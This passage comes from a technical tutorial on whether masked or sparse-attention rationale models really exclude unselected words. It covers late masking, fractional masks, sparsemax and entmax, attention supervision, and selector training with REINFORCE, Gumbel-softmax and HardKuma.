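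Aniraj and colleagues call this *late masking*. They report results for classifiers of 200 bird species that used masks from a network trained to outline the birds. On ordinary photographs, masking the input gave 91.4 per cent accuracy and late masking gave 90.7, so a developer who tested only on such photographs might miss the fault. When the birds appeared against misleading backgrounds, the figures were 88.8 and 74.8. The late-masked model had evidently used the background, even though the mask was supposed to remove it.

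Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured the mixing more directly. They trained a simple classifier to predict features such as a smile or a hat from the vector for one part of a face, then compared its average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, for vectors from the correct part and from the wrong parts. With late masking in DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, average precision was only 0.018 higher for the correct part, compared with 0.265 higher when they masked the input. These are vision models, so the effect sizes may not carry over to text, but BERT mixes its tokens through the same kind of attention.

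Late selection is safe if the units being selected have not yet been mixed with each other. *Why do you think that?* (2020) selects two whole sentences and combines their separate summary vectors by taking the larger value in each entry. If each sentence goes through the encoder alone, dropping its vector excludes every word in it. The guarantee then applies to whole sentences and does not distinguish between the words within them.

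### Other routes into the predictor

A model can mask the right words in the right place and still pass on other information about the text. Sometimes this breaks the guarantee, and sometimes it is consistent with the guarantee but may surprise a reader.

When placeholders keep the selected words in their original places, the predictor also receives their positions and the length of the text. This is consistent with the guarantee, because two texts with the same mask have the same length and the same selected positions. But the predictor could in principle base a label on where the gaps are, so the mask itself can convey the answer. A later section discusses this danger.

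Positions also matter when someone inserts text. Chen and colleagues point out that an inserted sentence moves the original words, which may disrupt the predictor even if the selector leaves the insertion out. In a question-answering test, a misleading sentence lowered one two-part model's F1 from 77.1 to 72.1 when inserted at the end and to 40.9 when inserted at the beginning. The test can't separate the effect of shifted positions on the predictor from their effect on the selector, so it shows only that the location of the insertion mattered.

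The length of the full text can affect the prediction if the classifier adds up the vectors of the selected tokens and divides by that length. If "good" is the only selected token, the result is 0.5 times its vector in a two-word text and 0.1 times its vector in a ten-word text. Dividing by the number of selected tokens instead prevents this.

**The classification token.** BERT adds an extra token to the start of each text, and classifiers often read only that token's contextual vector. *What to Learn, and How* never masks this token. This is safe because the token starts out the same for every text and the paper's encoder runs after the masking. If the encoder ran on the full text first, the token's vector would already contain a summary of that text, and a classifier that reads only this vector would make the same prediction whichever other tokens were then masked.

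When the program blocks attention, it must also stop the classification token from attending to unselected words. To compare several parts of one picture, Aniraj and colleagues give each part its own copy of the token, which can attend only to that part. They apply the same restriction to *register tokens*, extra tokens that some vision transformers use as working space.

Some methods deliberately leave part of the input unmasked. *What to Learn, and How*, for example, never masks the question in MultiRC, so the guarantee there covers only the passage. A display that highlights three words of the passage should make clear that the predictor also received the whole question.

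**Shared encoders.** The selector and predictor may share an encoder, provided that the predictor runs it again on the masked text. In *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the encoder reads the full text, a small layer chooses the mask, and the same encoder then starts afresh on the selected words. The predictor's access to the full text is indirect and occurs in training, when the full texts shape the shared weights, although the paper says that "the predictor gets direct access to the original full text". The guarantee still holds because the weights are fixed by the time the model classifies a new review and contain nothing about that review's unselected words.

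Similarly, Yu and colleagues train an additional predictor that uses soft attention over the full input, then discard it and keep only the predictor that reads the highlight.

Sharing is dangerous when the predictor reuses the contextual vectors that the selector has already computed. Those vectors come from the full text, so reusing them amounts to masking at the pooling step. A recurrent predictor that starts from the selector's final state has the same fault, and a language model that reuses cached states can have it too. Reuse does save computation by avoiding a second pass. Aniraj and colleagues estimate that their two-stage image model needs roughly twice the computation.

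**Averaging over masked positions.** Some classifiers average the contextual vectors of all tokens instead of reading a classification token. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce masks for an existing classifier of DNA sequences, and multiplied each token's starting vector by its mask value. They expected a completely masked sequence to give roughly equal probabilities for every class, but with averaging it did not, because every masked position still contributed a vector to the average. They therefore applied the mask again to the encoder's output, just before averaging.

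With a mask of zeros and ones, their original set-up would have excluded the content of the masked tokens anyway. The leftover vectors shift the prediction, but they don't depend on what the masked tokens were. Averaging over all positions is much worse when the program blocks attention without also zeroing the vectors, because each unselected token then keeps its own information through every layer of the network. In "not good", the two positions would hold −3 and +1, which average to −1, so the masked word "not" would again make the text negative. Averaging only over selected positions gives +1.

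### Why fractional masks exclude nothing

Many models use mask values between zero and one, at least in training, because gradual changes are easier to learn from than sudden ones. If such values remain at prediction time, the proof fails at the step where both unselected tokens become zero. When $m_i = 0.01$, the products $0.01\,x_i$ and $0.01\,x'_i$ still differ wherever the original words do.

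A small mask value doesn't ensure a small effect either. A value of 0.01 turns the −3 of "not" into −0.03, but a later layer can multiply by 100 and recover the original number. Many networks also have a normalisation step that rescales each vector to a standard size, which cancels almost any positive factor if it acts directly on the masked vector. Even without either step, a value of 0.5 on "not" gives −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, so the half-masked word would still determine the sign of the total.

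Berman and colleagues chose fractional masks partly because they shrink a token's vector without changing its direction, which preserves its meaning. This is reasonable for a method that scores importance, but it does not exclude the token. Their classifier identified the broadest category of organism with 99.05 per cent balanced accuracy on full sequences and 98.39 per cent with the fractional masks, whose average value was 0.73. When they rounded the mask values to zero or one, accuracy fell to 76.42 per cent. Part of the fall may have occurred because the classifier never trained on sequences with gaps, but the fractional masks clearly left it with information that the rounded masks removed.

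The amount of leakage varies widely in practice. In their 2025 experiments, Aniraj and colleagues found that soft masks lowered accuracy on misleading bird backgrounds only from 86.1 to 85.7 per cent. In 2026, Aniraj and colleagues measured how often the region of a chest X-ray that best predicted a finding overlapped with the area radiologists had marked. The share was 0.76 when the model predicted with hard masks and used soft ones to pass back corrections during training, but 0.28 with soft masks throughout. These figures also depend on how well the model learned to find regions, so they don't measure leakage alone. A developer who wants masked content fully excluded has no reason to rely on a soft mask leaking little, because a model can train with fractional values and still predict with exact zeros and ones.

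### Checking an implementation

The program's structure establishes the guarantee, and tests help find where the code departs from that structure. An engineer can check a model as follows.

1. **Trace the inputs.** List everything that enters the predictor, including classification tokens, position numbers, starting states and cached vectors. Anything computed from the full text, apart from the mask, is a fault.
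2. **Freeze the mask.** Turn off dropout and other randomness, run the selector once, and confirm that every mask value is exactly zero or one. Save the mask and feed it to the predictor directly. Otherwise the selector may choose a new mask during the test, and a legitimate change in the output will look like a leak.
3. **Scramble the unselected words.** Replace them with random words from the vocabulary, keeping the number of tokens the same. The output probabilities should match the originals to within the tiny differences that appear when the same input runs twice. Repeat this for many texts and for random masks, including masks with a single selected token.
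4. **Check the gradients.** With the mask still frozen, compute the gradient of each output with respect to the starting vectors of the unselected tokens. Every entry should be zero. *Autoregressive Unsupervised Image Segmentation* (2020) uses the same idea to map which pixels can influence a given output. A non-zero entry reveals a leak, but a zero can also occur by chance at one particular input, so this check supplements the scrambling test.
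5. **Make sure the test can fail.** Move the mask to the pooling step on purpose and run the scrambling test again. It should now report differences. If it doesn't, the test isn't reaching the part of the program that matters.
6. **Turn the selector back on.** Scramble the unselected words once more and count how often the mask and the label change. Changes here don't violate the guarantee, but they show how strongly the label depends on words outside the highlight.

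## Sparse attention: limiting which tokens may carry weight

A hard mask needs a selector to produce it. An attention layer already computes a weight for every token, and *sparse attention* methods make some of those weights exactly zero, so the weights themselves might serve as a mask. Whether a zero weight removes a word from the prediction depends on the vector it multiplies.

### From softmax to sparsemax

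Softmax never gives a weight of zero, because it divides one exponential by a sum of exponentials, and an exponential is positive however low the score. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement that can give zeros. Given a list of scores $z$, *sparsemax* returns the closest list of valid weights:

$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \lVert p - z \rVert^2 .$$

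Here $\Delta$ is the *simplex*, the set of all lists of nonnegative weights that add up to one. For three tokens it is a triangle, and along each edge one weight is zero. If the scores differ by enough, the closest point of the triangle lies on an edge or at a corner, so some weights are zero.

To find that point, the program subtracts the same threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

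$$p_i = \max(0,\ z_i - \tau) .$$

The threshold has to make the weights add up to one. The algorithm finds it as follows.

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $1 + k \times (\text{the } k\text{th score})$ is greater than the sum of the $k$ highest scores.
3. Set $\tau$ to that sum minus one, divided by $k$.

If four tokens have scores 1.2, 0.8, −0.1 and −0.5, the comparison passes for $k = 2$, because 1 + 2(0.8) = 2.6 is greater than the sum of the top two scores, 2.0. It fails for $k = 3$, because 1 + 3(−0.1) = 0.7 is less than the sum of the top three, 1.9, and it also fails for $k = 4$. So $k$ is 2 and the threshold is (2.0 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. Subtracting the threshold from each score and setting negative results to zero gives the top two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the others zero.

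| Function | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Entmax with α = 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-2 attention | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold depends only on the scores above it. If the last score rises from −0.5 to 0.4, the sparsemax weights don't change, whereas the first softmax weight falls from 0.47 to 0.42. This helps with exclusion, because a token below the threshold doesn't affect the other tokens' weights. The drawback in training is that a small change to a zero-weight token's score doesn't affect the output, so the gradient doesn't indicate whether that score should rise.

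### Entmax, top-k and adjacent words

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, introduced a family of functions that contains both softmax and sparsemax. In *entmax*, a setting $\alpha$ (not to be confused with the attention weights $\alpha_i$) controls how readily zeros appear:

$$p_i = \max\big(0,\ (\alpha - 1)\,z_i - \tau\big)^{1/(\alpha - 1)} .$$

With $\alpha = 2$ this is sparsemax, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes softmax. *The Explanation Game* (2020) describes 1.5 as a popular choice. On the four scores above, this value keeps a third token, with a weight of 0.02. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) derives the gradient with respect to $\alpha$, so a network can learn how sparse its attention should be. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) uses entmax to handle long inputs rather than for explanation.

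*Top-k attention* is a simpler method that keeps the $k$ highest scores, sets the rest to −∞ and applies softmax. This limits the highlight to $k$ words, but $k$ is the same whether the evidence is one word or ten. Sparsemax and entmax let the number of highlighted words vary with the scores.

None of these functions takes word order into account, so the selected words may lie scattered across the text. Adding a penalty on differences between neighbouring weights encourages unbroken phrases:

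$$\arg\min_{p \in \Delta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert p - z\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} |p_{i+1} - p_i| .$$

Suppose the same four scores occur in the order 1.2, −0.1, 0.8, −0.5. Sparsemax gives (0.7, 0, 0.3, 0), which leaves out the second word. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the penalised version gives (0.7, 0.15, 0.15, 0), which selects a single three-word phrase. The second word's weight now comes from its neighbours' scores, so it is not a sign that the word was important in itself. SPECTRA, the two-part model from the robustness tests, uses a related kind of structured selection.

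### When a zero removes a word

A weight of zero removes a word completely if the vector it multiplies depends only on that word. In the "not good" example again, "not" has a value of −3 and "good" has a value of +1, with no mixing between their vectors. Weights of 0 and 1 give a sum of +1, so the −3 has no effect. If each word's score also depends only on that word, we can replace "not" with any word whose score stays below the threshold without changing the output.

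The scores need as much care as the vectors, because many models compute them from the whole text. An unselected word can then change the selected words' weights. Suppose a review's only nonzero weights fall on "good", worth +1, and "slow", worth −1. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give a total of +0.4. A word with zero weight could cause those weights to swap, which would change the total to −0.4 and reverse the label while the same two words stayed highlighted. Unless the program gives every selected word an equal share, the exclusion guarantee therefore holds here only if the exact weights stay fixed, not just which ones are zero.

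The model therefore needs an encoder that processes each word separately and a classifier that receives only the weighted sum. These requirements severely restrict the model. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so if the scores also ignore context, the two phrases have the same weighted sum and must get the same label, however powerful the later layers are. The model also has to treat "great" in "a great disappointment" the same way it does elsewhere.

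On some tasks, processing each word without its context reduces accuracy only slightly. On IMDb, Wiegreffe and Pinter's word-by-word network did nearly as well as the LSTM. But reviewers repeat their verdict many times in a long film review, and accuracy would probably fall more on tasks that depend on who did what to whom.

Some encoders mix each word only with its immediate neighbours. Giving one vector zero weight then does not remove the word at that position, because the vectors on either side also contain it. The word is removed only when all three vectors have zero weight. An accurate highlight would therefore mark each selected word and its neighbours. In BERT or an LSTM that reads in both directions, every vector can depend on every word, so by this rule the only safe highlight is the entire text.

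Martins and Astudillo's own experiment used contextual vectors. Their model classified a hypothesis as following from a premise, contradicting it or doing neither. Sparsemax attention reached 82.20 per cent accuracy on the test set, against 82.08 for softmax and 80.99 without attention, so setting some weights to zero did not lower accuracy. In one example, the premise describes a boy riding a camel through a crowded area, the hypothesis is that he is riding an animal, and only "rides", "on" and "camel" receive nonzero weight. Martins and Astudillo describe such words as key to the final decision.

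The zero weights do not show this, though it may be true. The network reads the premise from left to right, so its vector at "camel" may already contain information about "a boy". Information can also bypass attention, because the network that reads the hypothesis starts from the final state of the one that read the premise and passes its own final state directly to the classifier. Every word of the premise could therefore affect the answer even with an attention weight of zero.

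### Testing sparse attention on contextual vectors

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether this problem appears in trained models. They used an LSTM and a small two-layer transformer on IMDb, SST and newsgroup posts. They varied the sparsity with *sparsegen*, a function from *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (2018) that adds an adjustable parameter $\lambda$ to sparsemax. Sparsegen is the same as sparsemax at $\lambda = 0$, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ it sharpens the weights in the worked example from (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0).

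They first measured how many words influence each contextual vector. They computed the vector's gradients with respect to all the input words and took the entropy of the result, scaled so that 0 means one word has all the influence and 1 means every word has an equal share. With sparsemax, the averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.91. The LSTM on IMDb averaged 0.72, which in a 179-word review is about as dispersed as an even split among 40 words. A single nonzero weight on such a vector could bring in information from a large part of the review.

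Next they ranked the words by attention and compared the ranking with gradient-based importance, using Kendall's τ as Jain and Wallace had. They then repeated the comparison for the importance of the contextual vectors.

| Encoder and dataset | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Vectors, softmax | Vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
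| LSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

In the LSTM rows, sparse attention weights agree almost perfectly with the importance of the vectors but poorly with the importance of the words. Some of the agreement for vectors is automatic, because a zero weight guarantees that a vector adds nothing to the sum and therefore has no importance.

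Meister and colleagues go further and argue that sparsity may make attention a worse explanation, perhaps because the network responds by spreading information across more vectors. The evidence for this claim is weaker. On IMDb, attention's agreement with word importance fell as they increased sparsity, but results were mixed across datasets, and for the LSTM on SST the agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.45. Sparsemax also did not increase this spreading by their own entropy measure, which was slightly lower than with softmax in five of six comparisons.

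Another of their results may have the wrong sign. They report correlations of −0.41 to −0.94 between sparsegen's $\lambda$ parameter and how widely importance is spread over the words, and conclude that more sparsity means more spreading. But they also state that a larger $\lambda$ means more sparsity, so a negative correlation would mean less spreading. Either the table or the interpretation must be wrong, so this result can't support the stronger claim that more sparsity means more spreading. Their main conclusion, that sparse attention over contextual vectors does not identify a small set of influential words, doesn't depend on this result.

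A later survey, *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), accepts that conclusion but adds that sparsity "decreases plausibility". This seems to misread Meister and colleagues, who wrote that sparsity may make it less plausible that attention can serve as an explanation. They used "plausible" in its everyday sense and did not compare the weights with words that people had marked. They also acknowledge a contrary result from *The Explanation Game*, which found that sparsity made attention more useful on that paper's own measure of explanation.

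### Zeros in every layer

Recent work on transformers makes attention sparse throughout the network. This could solve the problem that Meister and colleagues found, because a word can then reach the classifier only through a chain of nonzero weights from layer to layer. If no such chain exists and the pattern of weights stays fixed, the word is excluded for the same reason as when a program blocks attention in every layer.

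*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) illustrates the idea with small four-layer transformers that add two-digit numbers. An ordinary model and a sparse one both add correctly, but the ordinary model spreads its attention widely, while the sparse one attends first to the digits it has to add and then to the carried digit, if there is one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, such training penalizes the number of nonzero attention weights while constraining the model to perform as well as an ordinary one. Researchers have since applied the method to language models that had already been trained.

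Classifying reviews is very different from addition, and chains of attention across layers multiply quickly. If each token attends to only two tokens per layer, it can draw on four after two layers and as many as 4,096 after twelve. Attention can therefore look very sparse in every layer and still exclude nothing. A developer has to trace the chains to learn which words the model excluded, and even those words may have helped determine the pattern of weights.

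### Training attention to match human highlights

Another group of methods pushes the weights towards the words that people would mark. The training loss then has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} .$$

The training loss has one term that penalises wrong labels and another that penalises attention that differs from a human highlight or, in some versions, is too spread out.

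"Not good" shows why this cannot ensure faithfulness. With mixing, the output is −2 however the model divides its attention. If annotators mark "not", training can move all the weight to "not" and reduce the attention penalty to zero without changing the output. It could do the same with "good" if they had marked that instead. Both heat maps would match the annotations perfectly without showing how the model arrived at −2.

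Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) state in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* that their goal is plausibility. They trained LSTM classifiers on restaurant reviews, on social media posts that might contain hate speech, and on e-SNLI, a set of premise and hypothesis pairs in which people have marked the important words. They compared three additions to the loss: a penalty on the entropy of the attention weights, supervision from human annotations, and supervision from a rule that favours nouns, verbs and adjectives.

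All three made attention more plausible to some degree. The entropy penalty was the most delicate. At $\lambda = 0.06$ it lowered the F-score on e-SNLI from 0.815 to about 0.793. For a pair of sentences about two children on a rug, it left the attention on "with" in the premise and "rug" in the hypothesis, and "with" is not a convincing explanation. The penalty also keeps softmax, so the other words still have small positive weights. Supervision from the rule was more stable, but on the reviews and the social media posts the attention was only about as plausible as the rule itself.

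Encoder depth mattered more than any of the additions. With three or five LSTM layers instead of one, attention matched the human marks less closely under every method. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it remains doubtful whether deep transformers can produce plausible attention.

Supervising a transformer's attention directly can bring it much closer to human highlights. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) supervised one of BERT's 144 attention heads. The score for overlap with human highlights rose from 0.130 to 0.539, and classification hardly changed. They describe the resulting explanations as more faithful, but their deletion tests gave mixed results. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013 (lower is better), while comprehensiveness fell from 0.447 to 0.417 (higher is better).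 The method also worked about equally well on any head in layers 6 to 11, which suggests that a match with human highlights in one head reveals little about the other 143.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether supervising a transformer's top-layer attention also changes the rest of the network. They trained the model on SST, using target highlights that they derived from the dataset with a simple rule. They measured AUC, the chance in per cent that a highlighted word ranks above one that isn't highlighted, so 50 is no better than guessing. When they ranked words by top-layer attention, supervision raised the AUC from 35.6 to 78.6. When they ranked words with DecompX, a method that tracks each token's contribution through all the layers, the AUC was 58.5 before supervision and 58.4 after it.

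The supervision changed the heat map but, as far as DecompX could detect, did not change which words the model relied on. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the model learned to "hide" its reliance on other words in the lower layers, where the penalty did not apply. DecompX gives only an estimate, but the match with human highlights improved only in the top layer, which also fits this explanation.

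When they supervised a combination of the attention weights from every layer and forced the penalty close to its minimum, the model did come to rely on the marked words. The score from a version of DecompX that leaves out the final classifier rose from 57.5 to 81.3. But F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on SST and also fell on all four sets of reviews from other sources, whereas changing the top-layer attention had barely lowered F1.

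In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) supervised attention with randomly chosen words as well as with human highlights, a comparison earlier studies had left out. The random words often improved classification by a similar amount. The researchers suspect that both kinds of supervision act as noise that prevents the model from memorising its training data. They also explained the predictions with SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to the output. SHAP's explanations did not tend to match the human highlights more closely when attention did.

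One of their experiments does show an effect specific to human highlights. They planted a misleading clue in some of 500 film reviews by replacing punctuation with exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. With the clue in 75 per cent of the training reviews, an ordinary BERT classifier scored an F1 of only 0.55 on unaltered reviews. Supervision with human highlights, using one of the penalties they tried, raised this to 0.83, while supervision with random words raised it only to 0.57. So supervised attention can change what a model relies on. But the model supervised with human highlights scored only 0.01 on reviews where the punctuation pointed the wrong way, because it still relied heavily on punctuation that it had been trained not to highlight.

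## How the selector learns which words to choose

The attention penalties in the previous section need marks on the important words, from people or from a rule. A selector usually has to learn without them. For example, the training data may include a five-star rating for a beer's appearance but not show which words of the review justify it. The selector can learn which words are useful only from a predictor that can already use them, and the predictor can learn only from the words that the selector passes on, which Dai and Goebel call a "chicken and egg" problem.

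The yes-or-no choice also makes the selector hard to train. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which the program calculates how the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly, then moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the selector keeps words that score above 0.5 and gives "great" a score of 0.30. Raising the score to 0.31 doesn't change the mask, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. Gradient descent therefore can't determine whether "great" should have a higher score. At exactly 0.5, the mask changes abruptly and the gradient is undefined.

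### The joint objective

Lei and colleagues made the choice random. For each word, the selector outputs a probability $q_i$ of selecting it, and the program draws a mask $m$ from these probabilities. With $p$ for the predictor and $y$ for the true rating on a scale from 0 to 1, the cost of a mask is

$$\text{cost}(m) = \lVert p(m \odot x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i |m_i - m_{i-1}| .$$

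The squared error keeps the predictions accurate. The $\lambda_1$ term adds a penalty for every selected word, and the $\lambda_2$ term adds one whenever the mask switches between zero and one, which favours unbroken phrases. In the beer experiments, $\lambda_2$ was twice $\lambda_1$. The penalty for three adjoining words in the middle of a review was then $3\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2 = 7\lambda_1$, while the penalty for three scattered words was $3\lambda_1 + 6\lambda_2 = 15\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_1$ at 0.0003, the penalties are 0.0021 and 0.0045. A full-text model had an average squared error of about 0.009, so the penalties were large enough to matter. Without them, the selector could select the whole review, and the result would be an ordinary classifier.

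Training minimises the average cost over all the masks that the selector might draw, adjusting both networks together:

$$\min \ \sum_{(x,y)} \mathbb{E}_{m \sim q(m \mid x)}\big[\text{cost}(m)\big] .$$

This average has a gradient because it changes smoothly with the probabilities, even though each mask consists of zeros and ones. But a review of 145 words has $2^{145}$ possible masks, or about $4 \times 10^{43}$, which is too many for any computer to sum over.

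The simplest selector reads the text, then decides separately whether to select each word. Lei and colleagues also built a recurrent version that takes its earlier choices into account, which helps it select whole phrases and avoid selecting the same word twice. The recurrent version learned faster, but its final advantage was small. When the task was to select words about a beer's appearance, its choices fell in the right sentences 1.5 percentage points more often.

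The objective rewards accurate predictions from short highlights, whether or not people would choose the same words. Dai and Goebel think this is right. They argue that if a model predicts cancer from a radiology report because of the hospital's name, it should highlight that name so the doctor knows not to rely on the prediction.

### REINFORCE: learning from random masks

Lei and colleagues rewrote the gradient so that the program can estimate it from a few masks. Let $\theta$ stand for the selector's learned numbers. The selector affects the cost only through the mask, so only $q$ depends on $\theta$:

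$$\nabla_\theta \sum_m q(m \mid x)\,\text{cost}(m) = \sum_m \text{cost}(m)\,\nabla_\theta\, q(m \mid x) .$$

The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log q = \nabla q / q$, so we can replace $\nabla q$ with $q\,\nabla \log q$:

$$\sum_m q(m \mid x)\,\text{cost}(m)\,\nabla_\theta \log q(m \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim q(m \mid x)}\big[\text{cost}(m)\,\nabla_\theta \log q(m \mid x)\big] .$$

The right-hand side is an average over masks, so the program estimates it by drawing a few masks, computing the expression in brackets for each and taking the mean. This method, called REINFORCE, comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Training the predictor doesn't require REINFORCE, because once the program has drawn a mask, the prediction error has an ordinary gradient with respect to the predictor's parameters.

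A small example shows why the estimates are noisy. Suppose the selector decides on each word separately and turns a score $s_i$ into the probability $q_i = \sigma(s_i) = 1/(1 + e^{-s_i})$. The estimated gradient for the score is $\text{cost}(m) \times (m_i - q_i)$. Let every $q_i$ be 0.5, and let the cost be 0.9 for masks that include "great" and 1.0 for masks that leave it out. For the score of "great", a mask that includes the word gives an estimate of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and a mask without it gives 1.0 × (−0.5) = −0.5, so the average is −0.025. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the score rises, as it should. But each estimate is about twenty times as large as the average, and half of them have the wrong sign.

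Subtracting a typical cost, or *baseline*, reduces the variation between masks. It doesn't change the average, because $m_i - q_i$ averages zero. With a baseline of 0.95, both kinds of mask give exactly −0.025 for "great".

Irrelevant words still get a noisy signal, because a single number, the cost, is the feedback for every choice in the mask. For example, "the" has no effect on the cost. The cost minus the baseline is +0.05 or −0.05 depending on whether the mask includes "great", and $m_i - q_i$ for "the" is independently +0.5 or −0.5, so the estimate for "the" is +0.025 or −0.025 at random. The estimates for each irrelevant word are as large as those for "great" and cancel out only over many masks, and a beer review may contain a hundred such words.

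Lei and colleagues recognised the problem and suggested addressing it with baselines and tighter constraints on the selector. In their runs, both selectors produced poor highlights in the early passes through the data and good ones later.

### Gumbel-softmax: keeping the randomness separate

REINFORCE uses only the value of the loss, not the predictor's gradient with respect to the mask. That gradient could indicate, for each word, whether including more or less of it would reduce the loss. To use it, the program has to sample the mask in a differentiable way.

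*Gumbel-softmax* does this in three steps.

1. Draw two random numbers for each word, $G_1$ for keeping it and $G_0$ for dropping it, from a fixed distribution. The program gets each one by computing $-\ln(-\ln U)$, where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Add the difference to the word's score, giving $s_i + G_1 - G_0$. This total is positive with probability exactly $\sigma(s_i)$, so keeping the word whenever the total is positive would be a correct random draw.
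3. Replace that sharp cut-off with a smooth curve:

$$S_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i + G_1 - G_0}{\tau}\right).$$

The random numbers do not depend on anything the network has learned, so the program can treat them as constants and compute how $S_i$ changes with $s_i$. Lowering the *temperature* $\tau$ moves $S_i$ closer to zero or one. If the total is 0.5, $S_i$ is 0.52 at a temperature of 5, 0.62 at 1 and 0.99 at 0.1.

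A low temperature gives nearly binary masks but erratic gradients. At 0.1, the slope of $S_i$ is 2.5 when the total is zero and about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ when the total is 2, so a few borderline words get strong corrections and the rest get almost none. Dai and Goebel therefore start training at a temperature of 5 and lower it gradually to 0.1.

Even at a low temperature, $S_i$ is a fraction, so the mask doesn't fully exclude any word. A common remedy is the *straight-through* method, which rounds $S_i$ to zero or one before masking the text but computes the gradient as if it had used $S_i$ itself. The predictor then trains on the same kind of hard mask that it will receive in use. However, because the gradient comes from a slightly different calculation than the loss, it can be wrong on average as well as noisy.

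*Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) was an early paper that used the Gumbel technique in a model like Lei and colleagues', to get "fast and stable convergence". According to Dai and Goebel, the technique has since become a standard component of such models.

### HardKuma: putting probability on exact zero and one

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, wanted random mask values that the program can differentiate but that are often exactly zero or exactly one, with no rounding. They started from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which produces numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, set its shape, and the selector outputs a pair of them for each word. The probability of a value below $k$ is

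$$F(k) = 1 - (1 - k^a)^b .$$

The program draws a mask value as follows.

1. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1.
2. Turn it into a Kumaraswamy value: $k = \big(1 - (1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}$.
3. Stretch the range so that it extends a little beyond both ends, for example from −0.1 to 1.1: $t = -0.1 + 1.2\,k$.
4. Clip the result, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.

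Let $a$ and $b$ both be 0.5. If $u$ is 0.1, then $k$ is 0.036 and $t$ is −0.057, which clips to exactly 0. If $u$ is 0.5, the mask value is 0.575. If $u$ is 0.9, then $t$ is 1.076, which clips to exactly 1.

Stretching makes exact zeros possible. An unstretched Kumaraswamy value is never exactly 0, but every $t$ between −0.1 and 0 is set to 0. This happens whenever $k$ is below 0.1/1.2 = 0.083, so the probability of an exact zero is $F(0.083)$, or about 0.16 in the example. The probability of an exact one is $1 - F(0.917)$, about 0.21. Bastings and colleagues call the resulting distribution *HardKuma*.

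These formulas also give the expected length of the highlight, which is the sum over all words of one minus the probability of a zero and has an ordinary gradient. Lei and colleagues could compute the length penalty only for the masks they had drawn, and had to find a good $\lambda_1$ by trial and error. Bastings and colleagues instead choose a target length, and training raises the multiplier on the penalty while the model selects more than the target and lowers it while the model selects less. When they tried the same scheme with Lei and colleagues' yes-or-no draws, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word.

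HardKuma did better than REINFORCE in their comparison. With 7 per cent of words selected, 89.8 per cent of HardKuma's selections for the palate rating fell in the right sentences, compared with 80.5 per cent for their own version of Lei and colleagues' model. On SST with five grades of sentiment instead of two, HardKuma's accuracy was 45.8 per cent and REINFORCE's was 42.2 per cent when each model selected about 40 per cent of the text.

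In use, the model picks the most likely of three outcomes for each word (exactly zero, exactly one or something in between) instead of drawing masks at random. If a value in between is most likely, the mask value is the average of the unstretched distribution. In the example above, the probability of a fraction is about 0.64, so this rule applies and the mask value would be 0.53. Exact zeros still exclude their words completely, but any word with a fractional value reaches the predictor, so a faithful display has to highlight it too. Bastings and colleagues count such words as selected. The exclusion guarantee then holds only if the exact mask values stay fixed, as with sparse attention weights.

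### An information bottleneck for setting the length

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, argue that ordinary length penalties push too hard for short highlights at the expense of accuracy. An *information bottleneck* is a representation that keeps as little information about the input as possible while keeping what the output requires. Their bottleneck is the highlight, which consists of whole sentences. From this principle they derive the loss

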